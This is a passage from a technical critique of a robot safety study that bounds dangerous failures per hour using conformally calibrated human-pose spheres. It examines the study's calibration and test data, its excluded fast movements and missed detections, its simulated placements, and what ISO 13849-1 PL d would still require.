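The last row uses the network's own uncertainties and assumes that its errors follow a normal distribution. The bound is one dangerous failure in about 62 hours, a rate roughly 17,000 times that with conformal calibration. The network's uncertainties were far too small, and the calibration corrected this.

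The method in the first row starts with a conformal set around the current pose and expands it at two metres per second in every direction. It has a lower PFH_D than the main method, but its median volume is 7.6 times as large, so the robot has to stop more often. The method in the second row has the lowest PFH_D, but its volumes are about 4.6 times those of the main method.

The formula for PFH_D does not contain the conformal confidence level of 99.99%. A designer could have doubled the radii of the uncalibrated spheres by hand, which would give about the same median volume as the main method, and the same test could have produced an hourly figure for those spheres too. The evidence that the radii are large enough comes from the test, although conformal calibration is a good way to choose them.

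The conformal guarantee could have supplied a value for P(F). If each of the 130 spheres misses with a probability of at most 10⁻⁴, the chance that at least one misses is at most 1.3%, which happens to equal the measured bound. But the conformal bound would hold only on average over calibration sets, and only if the calibration person's movements were exchangeable with everyone else's. Measuring P(F) avoids the exchangeability assumption but requires the test recordings to represent the workers.

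### One person for calibration and another for the test

Ionescu, Papava and colleagues (2014) made the recordings for *Human3.6M*. They filmed 11 professional actors in a laboratory, within an area of about four by three metres. The actors performed everyday scenes such as eating, making phone calls, sitting down and walking a dog, but none that involved working at a machine. The robot team trained on five actors, calibrated on half the recordings of a sixth, and tested on a seventh.

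Half of one actor's recordings lasts about 12 minutes and contains at most about 40,000 windows. Only about four of these windows have errors above the 99.99th percentile, so the size of each sphere depends on a few errors that may all come from one quick movement.

The test person's joints were outside their spheres in 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ of cases, compared with the intended 10⁻⁴. In an earlier version of the paper, spheres calibrated to contain 99% of joint positions missed 1.75%, which the team attributed to faster movements in the test data. In *CUPS*, Zhang and Carlone (2025) also note that data on human poses are "not fully exchangeable", and derive bounds on the resulting loss of coverage.

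Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, show what a guarantee for new people would require. Their method makes predictions for a member of a new group, such as a pupil from a new classroom. With K calibration groups, each group gets a total weight of 1/(K + 1), however many observations it contains, and the remaining 1/(K + 1) goes to an infinitely large error. If each person is a group, one calibration person supports a guarantee of at most 50% for somebody new, and 99.99% requires 9,999 people. The spheres probably do much better than that in practice because people move in similar ways, but a guarantee that relied on this similarity would have to assume it.

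The test has the same weakness. The effective sample size corrects for overlapping windows, but all the windows show one person. The 99.999% confidence therefore covers chance variation in how this actor moved during the recordings, but not differences between this actor and a factory worker.

The team also removed all test data in which a body part moved faster than two metres per second, because ISO 13855 and the shield assume that no body part moves that fast. The earlier version assumed a limit of 1.6 metres per second, which the test person exceeded. A worker who stumbles and throws out an arm could easily exceed two metres per second, and the hourly figure does not cover this.

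### A person who is always in view

Every test window shows one person whose joints the system is already tracking. The hourly figure therefore excludes complete failures to detect a person, the most important kind of error for a person detector.

The system treats an image without a person as unfamiliar, so the robot runs out of valid predictions and stops. This is safe, but it severely limits how much work the robot can do. To let it run in an empty cell, the designer would need a way to tell an empty image from one in which the detector has missed someone. In the earlier version, the team left handling people who enter and leave the workspace for future work.

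Including such misses would greatly change the calculation. A joint just outside its sphere almost never leads to a contact, so the simulation found only four. If the system misses the whole person, there are no spheres, and a contact is likely whenever the person is in the robot's path. The team assumes that the person is in the path for 2.3 minutes, or 3,450 frames, per hour. If every missed frame counted as dangerous, the detector could miss the person in at most about three of every ten billion such frames.

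### Where the simulation puts the person

The contact probability also depends on where the simulation places people. The team placed them within ten metres of the robot, which put them in its path for 2.3 minutes per hour. If contacts increase in proportion to this time, 2.5 minutes would push PFH_D above 10⁻⁶. A person in the path for the whole hour would raise it to 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, which is only PL a. The team recommends matching the placements to the real situation, so a plant would have to measure how its workers use the cell.

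Random placement also makes prediction failures independent of the distance to the arm. In practice, people next to a robot reach, lean and dodge, and these movements are probably harder to predict than walking across an open floor.

The 2.65 × 10¹¹ placements overstate the amount of evidence, because they all reuse the same few hundred failed predictions, each about 600 million times. The second binomial bound therefore applies to these failures, not to failures in general. If 1% of real failures were sudden lunges towards the robot, with a contact probability of one in a hundred million, they alone would add 10⁻¹⁰ to P(D given F), more than the entire bound of 8.1 × 10⁻¹¹. If the test contained only about 24 independent failures, as in the reconstruction above, there would have been a 79% chance that it included no such lunges.

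### What PL d would still require

The team states its result only for the simulated test distribution, and describes a bound on PFH_D as "necessary but not sufficient" for a performance level. ISO 13849-1 also requires a suitable control architecture, tests that reveal faults, and measures against common causes of failure, systematic faults and software faults. The system has a single channel with no redundant hardware, so it cannot by itself meet Category 3, an architecture in which no single fault may disable the safety function.

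This may be less of an obstacle than it was. According to IBF Solutions, the 2025 robot standards largely dropped the blanket requirement for Category 3, and became harmonised standards under the EU's Machinery Directive in September 2026. In *The new robotics standard ISO 10218*, an interview published by the robot controls maker KEBA, Markus Winter explains that Category 3 is no longer mandatory if PFH_D is low enough, and asks whether single-channel safety systems will follow.

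Even so, the published figure uses 95% of the limit for PL d. Together, the cameras, the computer, the robot's brakes and everything else in the chain would have to stay within the remaining 5 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, a rate in the PL e range.

The shield also requires a fixed upper limit on the delay of the pose measurement, but the team reports only a median computing time of 66 milliseconds, which is longer than the 40 milliseconds between frames. They list real-time guarantees as future work, along with a larger and more varied set of movements for the PFH_D calculation.

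The team also ran the system on a real robot arm, and in every test the arm stopped before the operator could reach it. These tests show that the approach can work on a real robot, but they add almost nothing to the evidence for the hourly figure of 9.5 × 10⁻⁷, because they used a single depth camera and that figure is based on two ordinary cameras.
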